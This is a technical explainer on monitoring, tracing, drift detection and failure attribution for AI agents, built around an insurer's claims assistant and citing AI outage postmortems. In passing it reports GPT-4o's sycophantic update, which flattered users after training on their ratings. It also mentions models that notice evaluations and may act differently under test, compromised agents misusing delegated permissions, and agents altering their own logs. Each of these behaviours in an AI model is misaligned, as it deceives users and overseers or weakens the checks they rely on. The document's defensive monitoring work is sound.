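A trace can record one agent delegating a task to another like any other handover, but agents often run as separate programs with separate logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a group of agents that help engineers query telemetry. The developers had five of the agents record their model and tool calls as traces. These traces let the developers connect a wrong answer to the routing decision or call that produced it. Because each agent writes its own log, following one request across agents requires joining the logs afterwards. The paper suggests passing trace identifiers in the messages between agents, which would make the joining unnecessary.

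Honeycomb says every agent needs its own name on its spans, since spans without one appear as "Unknown" in the company's display. It also says the delegating agent should record the `invoke_agent` span, while the receiving agent records its own model and tool calls. That way, if the receiving agent crashes before it sends any telemetry, the delegating agent's span still shows that a handover took place and when. Honeycomb's documentation also calls for copying a failed tool call's error to the parent span, so that a search for agents with problems includes those whose own spans would otherwise show no error.

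Shared identifiers show that one agent called another, but not whether it was allowed to make the request. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, point out that permissions can go wrong when agents delegate tasks, letting a compromised agent get others to do things it isn't allowed to do itself. The record of a handover should therefore include the person the first agent is acting for, the permission it passes on and the limits on that permission. For an agent that arranges floor repairs, the permission and its limits could be recorded as "Repair quotes only, up to $3,000".

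Even good identifiers have limited value between companies. The builder's agent may attach the insurer's trace ID to every span, but the builder keeps the spans. The insurer still has to ask the builder what happened, though it can quote the trace ID when it does.

### Cost and privacy

A year of the insurer's own records would fit on a laptop. If the seven spans take up 7 kilobytes per claim and the text of the prompt and summary takes up another 13, then 20,000 claims a day produce 400 megabytes of records daily, or about 146 gigabytes a year.

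Agents are more expensive to record, because a model usually receives the whole history of the task again at every call. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls per claim and each adds 2 kilobytes to the history. The saved prompts then grow from 2 kilobytes to 100:

```
2 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 2 × 1,275 = 2,550 kilobytes per claim
```

That is 51 gigabytes a day for the same 20,000 claims, over a hundred times as much as before. Saving only the new text at each call would reduce it to 2 gigabytes. An engineer could still reconstruct any prompt, as long as the agent never shortened or rewrote its history.

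*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. In 57% of their organisations, observability cost more than the infrastructure it covered, and half had received an unexpected telemetry bill that year. The survey covered all telemetry, not only records of AI.

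Full text is also the most sensitive part of a trace. Claims contain addresses, bank details and photographs of people's homes, and a trace copies them into a system that many engineers can search. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) calls for a shared format for agents' traces with privacy protections from the start, including rules on who may read the records and how long companies keep them. The insurer can keep customers' text in a separate store with stricter access and put only a reference in the span. It might delete the text after a few months unless the customer has appealed or the law requires keeping it longer. The policy clauses are the insurer's own documents, so their identifiers can stay in the trace for years.

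### Keeping only some traces

Many companies reduce the cost by sampling, which means keeping only a fraction of traces. In the simplest method, the component that starts a trace decides at random whether to keep it, and the flag at the end of the header passes that decision on. If each component instead decided independently, with a 1% chance of keeping its span, all seven spans of a claim would be kept only once in 10¹⁴ claims on average.

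Now suppose a fault affects 1 claim in 10,000 and the insurer keeps 1% of its traces at random:

```
20,000 claims a day × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.02 faulty traces a day
```

The insurer stores one faulty trace about every 50 days on average, and in that time the fault affects 100 customers. The chance that none of those 100 faulty traces was stored is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The insurer would have to wait about 150 days to have a 95% chance of storing at least one.

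The same 1% sample is enough for studying common problems. If half the claims slow down, it still leaves 100 slow traces a day to study. Kovrr's *OTel Report 2026* (2026) contrasts recurring problems with single events, using the example of Dapper, Google's tracing system, which kept one trace in 1,024. A slowdown recurs, so a later sample will catch it, but someone who wants to know who authorised a particular action will find that 99.9% of the record is missing.

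When a trace starts, a program can better decide whether to keep it by using the information it already has. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available at that point, including the operation, the provider and the requested model, so the insurer could keep every trace for a newly introduced model. The decision can't take into account how the claim turns out, because that isn't yet known.

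The alternative is tail sampling, in which the collector holds all the spans until the trace is complete and then applies rules to decide whether to keep it. The insurer could keep every trace with an error, every trace that took over ten seconds, every payment above $1,500, and 1% of the remainder. If the fault in 1 of 10,000 claims produces an error message, the insurer would store two examples a day instead of one every 50 days. The collector still has to receive and briefly hold every span, so tail sampling saves storage but not the work of producing and sending the spans.

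Tail sampling misses faults that don't show in the trace by the time the collector decides whether to keep it. When the language model describes a slow leak as a sudden escape of water, every component reports success, and the timing and amount are normal. The trace has a 1% chance of being kept, the same as under random sampling. Broken traces also cause losses. If the payment tool never received the trace ID, its error is recorded in a separate trace, so the collector keeps the trace of the failed payment and discards the trace of the claim that led to it.

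Some evidence arrives weeks later, when a reviewer overturns a decision or a customer complains. To prepare for this, the insurer can keep a short record of every claim, with the versions, passage identifiers, decision and payment reference, and store the bulky text for only a sample of claims. At 1 kilobyte each, the short records add up to about 7 gigabytes a year.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend basing the amount of monitoring on the risk of each use, rather than on engineering budget as many companies do now. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. Their best example of how this saves computation is Anthropic, which used to run a compute-intensive check for policy violations on all its models' traffic. Running a light check on everything and the intensive one only on what looked risky reduced the extra computation from 23% to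 about 1%. This approach can miss dangerous cases that the light check doesn't flag, a weakness it shares with tail sampling.

In its guidance on detecting agents' failures, Partnership on AI lists three factors that can call for closer attention: the stakes of an action, whether it can be reversed, and how much the agent can do. Payments are hard to reverse, so the insurer has good reason to record all of them in full, however much it records about other actions.

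### Protecting the records

If the payment tool can edit its own log, an entry showing a single payment is poor evidence that it paid only once. A faulty clean-up job can accidentally delete the entries an engineer most needs, and a tool that repeats a payment may overwrite the first entry with the second. An agent that can run any program on a machine can change the log files stored there, perhaps only to free disk space. An intruder who takes over a component will want to remove traces of the break-in.

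Operators can protect records by sending each one immediately to a separate store that accepts additions but no changes or deletions. The component that produces the records gets a credential that only lets it add entries. The store and the system should have different administrators, because otherwise one stolen password would give access to both.

A chain of hashes makes tampering visible. The store computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

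```
h(n) = H(h(n − 1), record n)
```

Here H is the hash function. If someone alters record 500, h(500) changes, and so does every later hash. An intruder with full control of the store could recompute the whole chain, so the insurer should copy the latest hash to an outside party every hour. Any change to a record more than an hour old would then produce a mismatch. The chained record should contain only a reference to the customer's text and a hash of it, so that the insurer can later delete the text without breaking the chain.

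Append-only storage preserves what a component wrote, including anything false. If a faulty payment tool sends $12,000 and records $1,200, the store will keep the wrong figure for years. To catch this, the insurer has to compare records from separate sources, here the orchestrating program's request, the payment tool's entry and the bank's statement. If each component numbers its entries consecutively, a missing number shows that a record never arrived. The machines' clocks also need to agree, or a payment may appear to precede the decision to pay.

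### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

Telemetry software runs on the same machines and networks as everything else, so it can also bring them down. Cloudflare's debugging tools slowed its network during the 2025 outage. A year earlier, telemetry caused an outage that disrupted all of OpenAI's services for more than four hours.

In *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, OpenAI reports that it runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed by software called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, which does the cluster's work, such as running models. To monitor the control planes better, engineers wrote a new telemetry service, which worked as expected on a test cluster on 10 December.

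The next day the engineers began to install the new service everywhere. Its settings caused every machine in a cluster to send the control plane resource-intensive requests, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work per request grew in proportion to cluster size, a cluster with ten times as many machines had a hundred times the load, which explains how a small test cluster could look fine. Before the rollout, the engineers had checked how much memory and processing power the service would use, but not how much work it would create for the control plane.

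The data plane could mostly run without the control plane, but services needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses, so services seemed healthy for up to 20 minutes after their control plane failed, and the rollout continued. When the copies expired, the services could no longer find each other, and their new lookups put even more load on the control plane.

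Monitoring alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time that day, three minutes before customers noticed anything, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. They knew they had to remove the new service, but they could only do so through the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept the command. They simultaneously tried to shrink the clusters, block new requests to the control planes, and give the control planes more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38.

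OpenAI promised to roll out such changes in stages while monitoring both the clusters and the services running on them. It also planned to set up an emergency route to the control plane, run tests with deliberately bad changes, and make the data plane less dependent on the control plane.

The insurer should put its telemetry software on the dependency map, with an arrow from every component that can't work when the software malfunctions. Components can send their spans in the background and discard them if the collector doesn't respond, so that a full disk at the collector doesn't stop 20,000 claims. Payments may need the opposite rule, with the payment tool holding the money until it can save its short record, though customers would then have to wait whenever the record store is down. The 20 families a day who need a hotel room can't wait long, so the insurer might keep a second store for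 them, or have a clerk fill in a paper form.

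## Detecting that behaviour has changed

Traces and short records let an engineer look up any claim she already doubts. She also needs a way to notice a change in the assistant's behaviour when nobody has questioned a claim. She can use five kinds of signal, listed here from the least to the most direct evidence of wrong decisions.

| Signal | In the claims assistant | Delay | Failures it can show | Failures it can't show |
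|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | Error messages, response times | Seconds | The supplier's outage, an expired credential | A wrong summary that arrives on time |
| Inputs | Share of claims of each type | Hours | A broken form, a new kind of claim | A bad update to the language model |
| Outputs | Share of claims approved, causes named in summaries | Hours | A jump in approvals | Errors on a small group of claims |
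| Graded quality | Verdicts on a sample of summaries | Days | A general rise in wrong summaries | Rare errors that the sample doesn't contain |
| Outcomes | Appeals, complaints, audits | Weeks or months | Harm that no earlier check revealed | Errors that nobody has a reason to report |

Outcomes are the measure closest to actual harm, but a biased one. A customer may appeal if the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, but has no reason to complain if it wrongly pays for a slow leak. Complaints may even fall if the language model starts to describe slow leaks as sudden escapes of water.

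### The population stability index

To tell whether inputs or outputs have shifted, engineers can sort them into categories and compare each category's share in two periods. The population stability index (PSI) combines the differences into one number. If q is a category's old share and p its new share, then:

```
PSI = sum over categories of (p − q) ln(p / q)
```

Suppose water damage, storm damage and theft made up 50%, 30% and 20% of claims last month, and 40%, 30% and 30% this month:

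```
(0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.3) ln(0.3/0.3) + (0.3 − 0.2) ln(0.3/0.2)
= 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 ≈ 0.063
```

Every term is zero or positive, so a fall in one category can't cancel a rise in another. If a category is empty in one of the periods, the formula gives no finite value, so analysts usually merge that category with a neighbouring one.

The alert threshold is 0.1 by convention, so this shift would not raise an alert. But the threshold does not account for the number of claims in each period. Even when nothing has changed, two samples of n claims in k categories differ by chance, and their index averages roughly 2(k − 1)/n. For two days of 20,000 claims, this average is 0.0002, so an index of 0.063 would be about 300 times what chance produces. For a small branch with 50 claims a day, the average is 0.08, and the index would exceed 0.1 by chance on more than a quarter of days.

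The usual threshold is also too high to catch some serious faults. Suppose the insurer receives 300 claims for slow leaks a day and the model begins to describe them all as sudden escapes of water. The share of summaries that mention a sudden escape rises from 20% to 21.5%, which gives an index of about 0.001. The insurer would do better to calculate the index for every day of the past year and set its own threshold just above the normal variation. It could also calculate a separate index for water claims, where the same 300 summaries make up a larger share.

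### Changes in inputs that do and don't matter

Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the unsolved problems in monitoring. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between its inputs and the correct outputs. An index of inputs covers only the first kind of change, and it doesn't show whether that change did any harm.

The index is 0.063 whether or not the shift in claims from water damage to theft affects the error rate. If the model gets 2% of summaries wrong for every type of claim, the overall error rate stays at 2%. If it gets 1% wrong for water and storm damage but 8% for theft, the overall rate rises from 2.4% to 3.1%, which is about 140 more wrong summaries a day.

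Results can also get worse while the inputs stay the same. In January the insurer might begin to cover slow leaks under its new policies. Customers would describe their leaks in the same words as before, but the correct decision would be different, and an assistant still using last year's clauses would refuse their claims. An update to the language model can do similar damage without any drift, because the claims and the correct answers stay the same and only the summaries change. An index of inputs would be near zero in both cases.

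A fixed set of test claims can distinguish the two kinds of change. If the insurer runs the same 500 claims with known answers through the live assistant every night, a change in the results must come from the assistant or from chance. The test claims need to resemble real ones because, as Rao and colleagues note, some models have detected that they were being evaluated and might behave differently in a test. The set also goes out of date, since it would contain no claims of a new type and someone has to correct its answers when the policies change.

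### Grading a sample

The most dependable way to measure quality is to have people grade a random sample of live claims. A reviewer should read the customer's form and the invoice and write down the cause and the amount before opening the model's summary, so that she doesn't adopt its mistakes.

Small samples reveal only large changes. Suppose 2% of summaries have been wrong in the past and the insurer wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when the rate really is 4%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%:

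```
n = ( (1.645 √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02) )² ≈ 390
```

The insurer therefore needs about 390 correctly graded cases. It would expect about 8 errors among them at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and should treat 13 or more as a sign that the error rate has risen.

The calculation assumes that the insurer knows the old rate. If it has to estimate that rate from another sample, it needs about 900 cases from before the change and 900 from after. Smaller changes require many more cases. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes about 5,200, even if the insurer knows the old rate.

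How quickly the reviewers detect a change depends on how many cases they grade each day. At 50 a day, they need about eight days to grade 390 cases. A rise to 4% adds 400 wrong summaries a day, so more than 3,000 extra wrong summaries would go out in that time. At 200 cases a day, the reviewers would need two days, and fewer than 800 would go out.

### Correcting for the grader's own errors

A language model can grade all 20,000 summaries every day at little cost, if it receives the customer's form and isn't simply asked whether the summary looks right. It will also make mistakes, some of them probably the same ones as the model it grades. Let s be the share of wrong summaries that it flags, and f the share of correct summaries that it flags by mistake. Then:

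```
true error rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)
```

Suppose a grader catches 80% of errors (s) and wrongly flags 2% of correct summaries (f). If it flags 5.12% of all summaries, the true error rate is 0.0312/0.78, or 4%. At a true rate of 2%, it would flag 3.56%. Grading mistakes make the two rates harder to tell apart, so the same test now takes about 990 cases instead of 390, which is manageable for a program that grades every summary.

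The larger problem is that the insurer has to know s and f. If an update from the grader's supplier raises f from 2% to 3% while the true error rate stays at 2%, the grader will flag 4.54% of summaries. An engineer who still uses the old f would calculate an error rate of 3.3% and start looking for a fault in the assistant.

People therefore have to grade some of the same summaries, including ones the program passed, and repeat this after each update. Estimating f is easy because most summaries are correct. Estimating s takes more work, since at an error rate of 2% people must read about 5,000 random summaries to find 100 wrong ones. The insurer could plant errors instead, but these may be easier to spot than natural ones. Human graders also have an s and an f, and having two people grade the same cases separately quickly shows how often they disagree.

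### False alarms

A sample shows that errors have become more common but not which of today's claims are wrong. To stop individual payments, the insurer needs a detector that examines each claim, and when errors are rare, most of its alerts will be false. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 daily claims are faulty, and the detector catches 90% of faulty claims and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

```
Real alerts:   20 × 0.90     = 18
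False alerts:  19,980 × 0.02 ≈ 400
Total                        ≈ 418
```

Only about 1 alert in 23 is real, and the detector still misses two faulty claims. Catching every faulty claim would raise the share of real alerts only slightly, to 20 in 420, or 1 in 21. Reducing false flags would help far more. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of correct claims.

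A second check on the 418 flagged claims would leave about 16 real alerts and 8 false ones if it performed as well as the first and its errors were independent. Two language models would probably share more errors than this assumes. Without a second check, the alerts would add more than 40% to the 1,000 claims that people already review each day, and so many false alarms would also make reviewers less attentive.

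False alerts become frequent when an engineer watches many charts. If she watches 50, and each has a 1% chance of a false alert on any day, she will get at least one on about 39% of days. She can require two bad days in a row before an alert, which removes most false alerts but delays every real one by a day.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Companies that supply language models have far more data than an insurer but still learn of some failures from their users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

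The longest fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic misrouted more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally caused models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The last fault came from new code for choosing the next word, which went live on 25 or 26 August (the account gives both dates). The code triggered a hidden defect in other software that sometimes excluded the most probable word.

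Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, roughly three weeks after the routing error began. It fixed the routing on 4 September and withdrew the changes behind the other two faults between 2 and 12 September.

The company had tested its changes with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), checks by engineers, and trial releases to small groups. The tests did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. They also gave noisy results. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

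A fault of this size is hard to detect in an average. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong anyway, and misrouting spoils a further 20% of the answers it affects. (These two figures are invented.) If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 2.16%, and the test above would need about 49,000 graded answers to detect the change. Among the misrouted requests alone, the rate rises from 2% to 22%, and 13 graded answers would be enough. An operator who groups results by server, model version or type of claim can therefore find faults that would be impractical to detect in the overall rate.

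The share of requests affected is also a poor measure of how many people notice. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Once that happened, their next messages were likely to go there too.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on the live service, where a routing error would show up. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The insurer can easily copy this test, since a claim form in English should hardly ever produce a summary containing Thai.

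### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and then withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

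Detection took about three days, compared with three weeks at Anthropic. The update went to all users at once and changed the model's general manner, so the effect was not confined to a small group that would be hard to see in an average.

OpenAI could have stopped the update earlier. It did well in automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was positive.

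The trial was a bad test for this failure because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, which OpenAI believes helped to cause the problem. OpenAI had therefore trained the model towards one of the measures the company then used to check it. The insurer would make the same mistake if it judged the assistant by customer satisfaction, which overpayments would improve.

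OpenAI now says it will block a release over testers' concerns even when the trial results look good. This will sometimes delay a harmless update, since testers' concerns can also be unreliable.

### Company accounts since then

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, written for the Codex team by Tibo (2025), reported that neither the main product figures nor the staff's own use had shown a problem. The team ran its tests separately on each type of hardware and removed some older machines that gave slightly worse results. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the machine that had produced the answer. The team also found a defect that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but no single large fault that explained the complaints.

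At least one fault seems to have remained after the investigation ended. Fitch, a user of Codex, writes that a version from 1 October 2025 removed settings that some programs need, so they ran very slowly without a clear error message. OpenAI corrected the fault on 9 January 2026, a day after he reported the cause. Fitch is describing his own discovery, though he includes the dates and numbers of the changes.

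Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, resembles the company's account of the previous year. Three changes to Claude Code had overlapped:

| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to save time | 4 March | 7 April |
| A defect that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April |

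Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The defect had passed human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. The instruction to write less had passed weeks of testing. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

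The company deliberately reduced the reasoning after tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. It misjudged whether its users preferred quality or speed, and better detection would not have helped with that. Fortune (2026) reports that by late April several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, which is among the latest outcome signals an operator can get.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a slower change. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI measured this only because a safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and asked for a check, and the level did not look alarming. The company investigated again after a larger rise with GPT-5.4. The cause was the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's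 goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, nearly 80 times as many goblins as other responses. The goblins were harmless, but a similar change in the claims assistant could be a slow rise in refusals for one group of customers.

These accounts cover only faults that somebody found, and each company chose what to publish, so they can't show how many similar faults went unnoticed. Complaints played a part in nearly every one of these cases, so an operator should make it easy for users to complain and should attach the trace ID to each complaint.

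### Whether agents know when they are wrong

If an agent stated higher confidence when it was right than when it was wrong, the insurer could send only the low-confidence claims to people. Researchers call this property discrimination. It differs from calibration, which means, for example, that an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. An agent that succeeds on 80% of all tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which claims to check.

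*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The two tests were GAIA, with 165 questions that require web searches and work with files, and τ-bench, with 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. Even the improvement on τ-bench is doubtful, because the paper's captions describe most models' confidence there as no better than chance at picking out correct answers, with modest success only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The results can't settle much either way because there were only 26 tasks.

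The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. For a claims assistant, ordinary code that recalculates the amount is probably more useful than asking the agent how confident it is.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found much the same with 100 programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). A second agent, built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, inspected the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

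| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Chance that a success got a higher estimate than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Random guesses would score 50% in the last column. Confidence fell during the work in 97% of Claude's runs, but it fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop was not a useful warning.

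The checking agent was less overconfident when the researchers told it to look for bugs than when they asked it whether the work was correct. The last column rose to 64% for Claude and 57% for Gemini, though with so few tasks these gains could be due to chance. GPT just gave lower estimates throughout, and rescaling its original estimates would have calibrated them better. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 a task instead of $0.23. An insurer that uses a model to check summaries should probably still ask it to find what is wrong, since asking it to confirm that a summary is correct seems to make it more likely to agree.

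A model's internal activity may predict its success better than its stated confidence does. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the internal states of three small open models to predict success on programming and database tasks, and their predictions were better than those of methods based on the models' output. The insurer can't do this itself with a hosted model, because the supplier returns only text, but it could ask the supplier to calculate a score from the model's internal states.

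### When detection has to be immediate

Most of these methods take hours or days, which is too slow for some actions. Partnership on AI's 2025 report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent while it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls a person.

How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes, whether its actions can be undone and how much autonomy it has. In the report's examples, stakes are high when an agent can reach sensitive personal or financial data, create legal liability, affect someone's health or alter critical code. Irreversible actions include transferring money, deleting records and sending messages. An agent that picks its own tools and remembers past sessions needs more monitoring than one with a fixed procedure. No single control will catch everything,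 so the report recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. The report also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

The report lists summarising content as a low-stakes task. In the claims assistant, though, the summary determines the payment, and for small claims no person sees it. Stakes depend on what other components do with an output, so an operator has to read these criteria together with the dependency graph.

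An operator can also delay an action so that it can still be cancelled. Customers with ordinary small claims can tolerate a delay of two days, so the insurer could hold their payments overnight and release them once an engineer has checked the day's approvals and the results of the test claims. If approvals had jumped, the engineer would stop the payments before any money left. A rise in errors from 2% to 4% could still go undetected until after the payments were released, because graded samples take days to reveal it.

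Hotel payments for families whose homes are uninhabitable can't wait overnight, so any check on them has to run immediately. Since the sum is fixed, a rule in ordinary code can confirm the amount and the reviewer's approval in a few milliseconds.

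## Tracing a failure back to its source

A detector can show an engineer that payments are wrong, but it rarely shows where the error began. The error appears at the payment tool because that is where the insurer can compare an amount with what it owed the customer. The tool may have worked correctly and sent exactly the sum it received. Every earlier component that received a wrong input may also have worked correctly and passed the error on, so the error often begins several steps before the payment tool.

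### What would establish an origin

A step is the origin of a failure if changing that step alone would have prevented it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, express this as a comparison between two runs:

```
Z(run) = 1 if the run fails, 0 if it succeeds
Step t is decisive if  Z(original run) = 1  and  Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
Origin = the earliest decisive step
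```

The steps before t stay the same, and the later steps adapt to the correction. The definition uses the earliest decisive step because correcting a later one can also prevent the failure. If a clerk had overwritten a wrong amount at the payment tool, the customer would have received the right sum, but the error would still have begun at an earlier step.

One successful rerun after a correction is weak evidence that the correction fixed the failure, because a language model may answer differently each time. If 30% of reruns succeed without any correction, one success after a correction could easily be luck. If 18 of 20 corrected reruns succeed, compared with 6 of 20 uncorrected ones, luck is an unlikely explanation.

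### Asking a language model to read the record

The cheapest method is to give a language model the record of a failed run and ask which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. The model returns the agent's name, the step number and an explanation. Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark for this task, and most later work starts from it.

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 systems of agents trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems; the exception was Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose agents browse the web and read files. Three experts divided the failures among themselves and marked the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for each failure. They discussed uncertain cases until they agreed, then checked one another's labels. The labelling took 84 hours, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of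 the labels. The experts worked from the logs and did not rerun the systems, so the labels are careful judgements about what a correction would have done.

GPT-4o named the agent at fault in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole record at once. It was best at finding the step at fault when it read one step at a time, but it was right in only 14.2% of cases, compared with an average of about 11.6% for random guesses. On the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that, in tests with a small model, many guesses on the Magentic-One runs were off by more than 30 steps.

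When the verdicts were totaled across runs, every method correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the source of the most decisive errors. An operator with dozens of failed runs can therefore use the totals to decide where to look first, even if the model is often wrong about individual runs.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of runs from automatically built systems and 35.7% of Magentic-One runs. These percentages fit totals of 63 and 28 runs, so the study probably used about half of the benchmark. If so, a single Magentic-One run would change the second figure by 3.6 points.

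### Checking each step against rules

An engineer can give a language model better evidence about a failed run by first checking the run against explicit rules. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) automates this. Its program has a language model write the rules from the failed run, the tool descriptions and any written policy, and each rule includes a condition for when it applies. In one example, a shopping agent reports 11 available T-shirt options, and a rule checks that number by recounting the options in the tool's reply. The program lists every violation with its evidence, and a language model uses the list to identify the step and the type of failure.

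Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs. Annotators had marked the first failure in each run that the agent never recovered from. On retail customer-service tasks, the list of violations raised GPT-5's accuracy in naming the step from 29.9% to 42.7%. On Magentic-One runs, the best version of AgentRx scored 36.4%, and GPT-5 alone scored 32.6%. On cloud incidents, the best version scored 82.5% and GPT-5 alone scored 80.2%, but the median run had only three steps, and that version used a checklist of failure types without the violations. The cheaper version of AgentRx cost $0.18 a run, compared with $0.05 for the model alone.

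A typical mistake is to attribute a failure to a real violation that is only a consequence of an earlier error. In one run, the coordinating agent mistakenly treated a PDF as downloaded and based the rest of its plan on that. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

### Walking backwards through a causal graph

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) traces failures without using a language model. It turns a log into a graph whose links represent consecutive actions by the same agent, messages between agents, and data produced by one action and used by another. It follows the links backwards from the visible error and collects every earlier action within a set distance. It then ranks these candidates by features such as their position in the run and the number of later actions that depend on them. This takes 0.12 seconds on average.

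AgentTrace ranked the right action first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. The test was favourable, though, because Wang invented all 550 cases, gave each a single cause and planted 60% of the faults in the second or third step. The position features alone reached 87.3%. Wang replies that early decisions also affect everything that follows in real systems, which is plausible, but the score is still weak evidence of how well AgentTrace handles logs whose faults lie elsewhere. Of the 28 cases AgentTrace got wrong, 12 had several plausible causes.

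An engineer who traces a failure back by hand can check each component's input and output against the facts, which AgentTrace doesn't do. If the eligibility-rule service received the wrong cause of damage, she checks the language model next. She stops when she finds a component that received correct inputs but produced a wrong output.

### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

With records of both failed and successful runs, an engineer can look for a version, data source or type of claim that is more common among the failures. These are possible causes, and the usual mistake is to forget how common each one is overall. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a safety benchmark. Responses from outside services delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks on agents, but this does not show that they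 are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the labelled test tasks used that route. A fuller analysis found no clear difference between routes.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares runs automatically. An open model reads each step, and a second program, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, examines the model's internal activity for signs of a decisive error. One of the program's inputs is how far that activity departs from the average in successful runs. ReCast identified the right step in 45.4% of Who&When's automatically built systems and 33.3% of the Magentic-One runs. Removing the comparison with successful runs lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on average, so most of the accuracy comes from other features.

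### Rerunning from a chosen step

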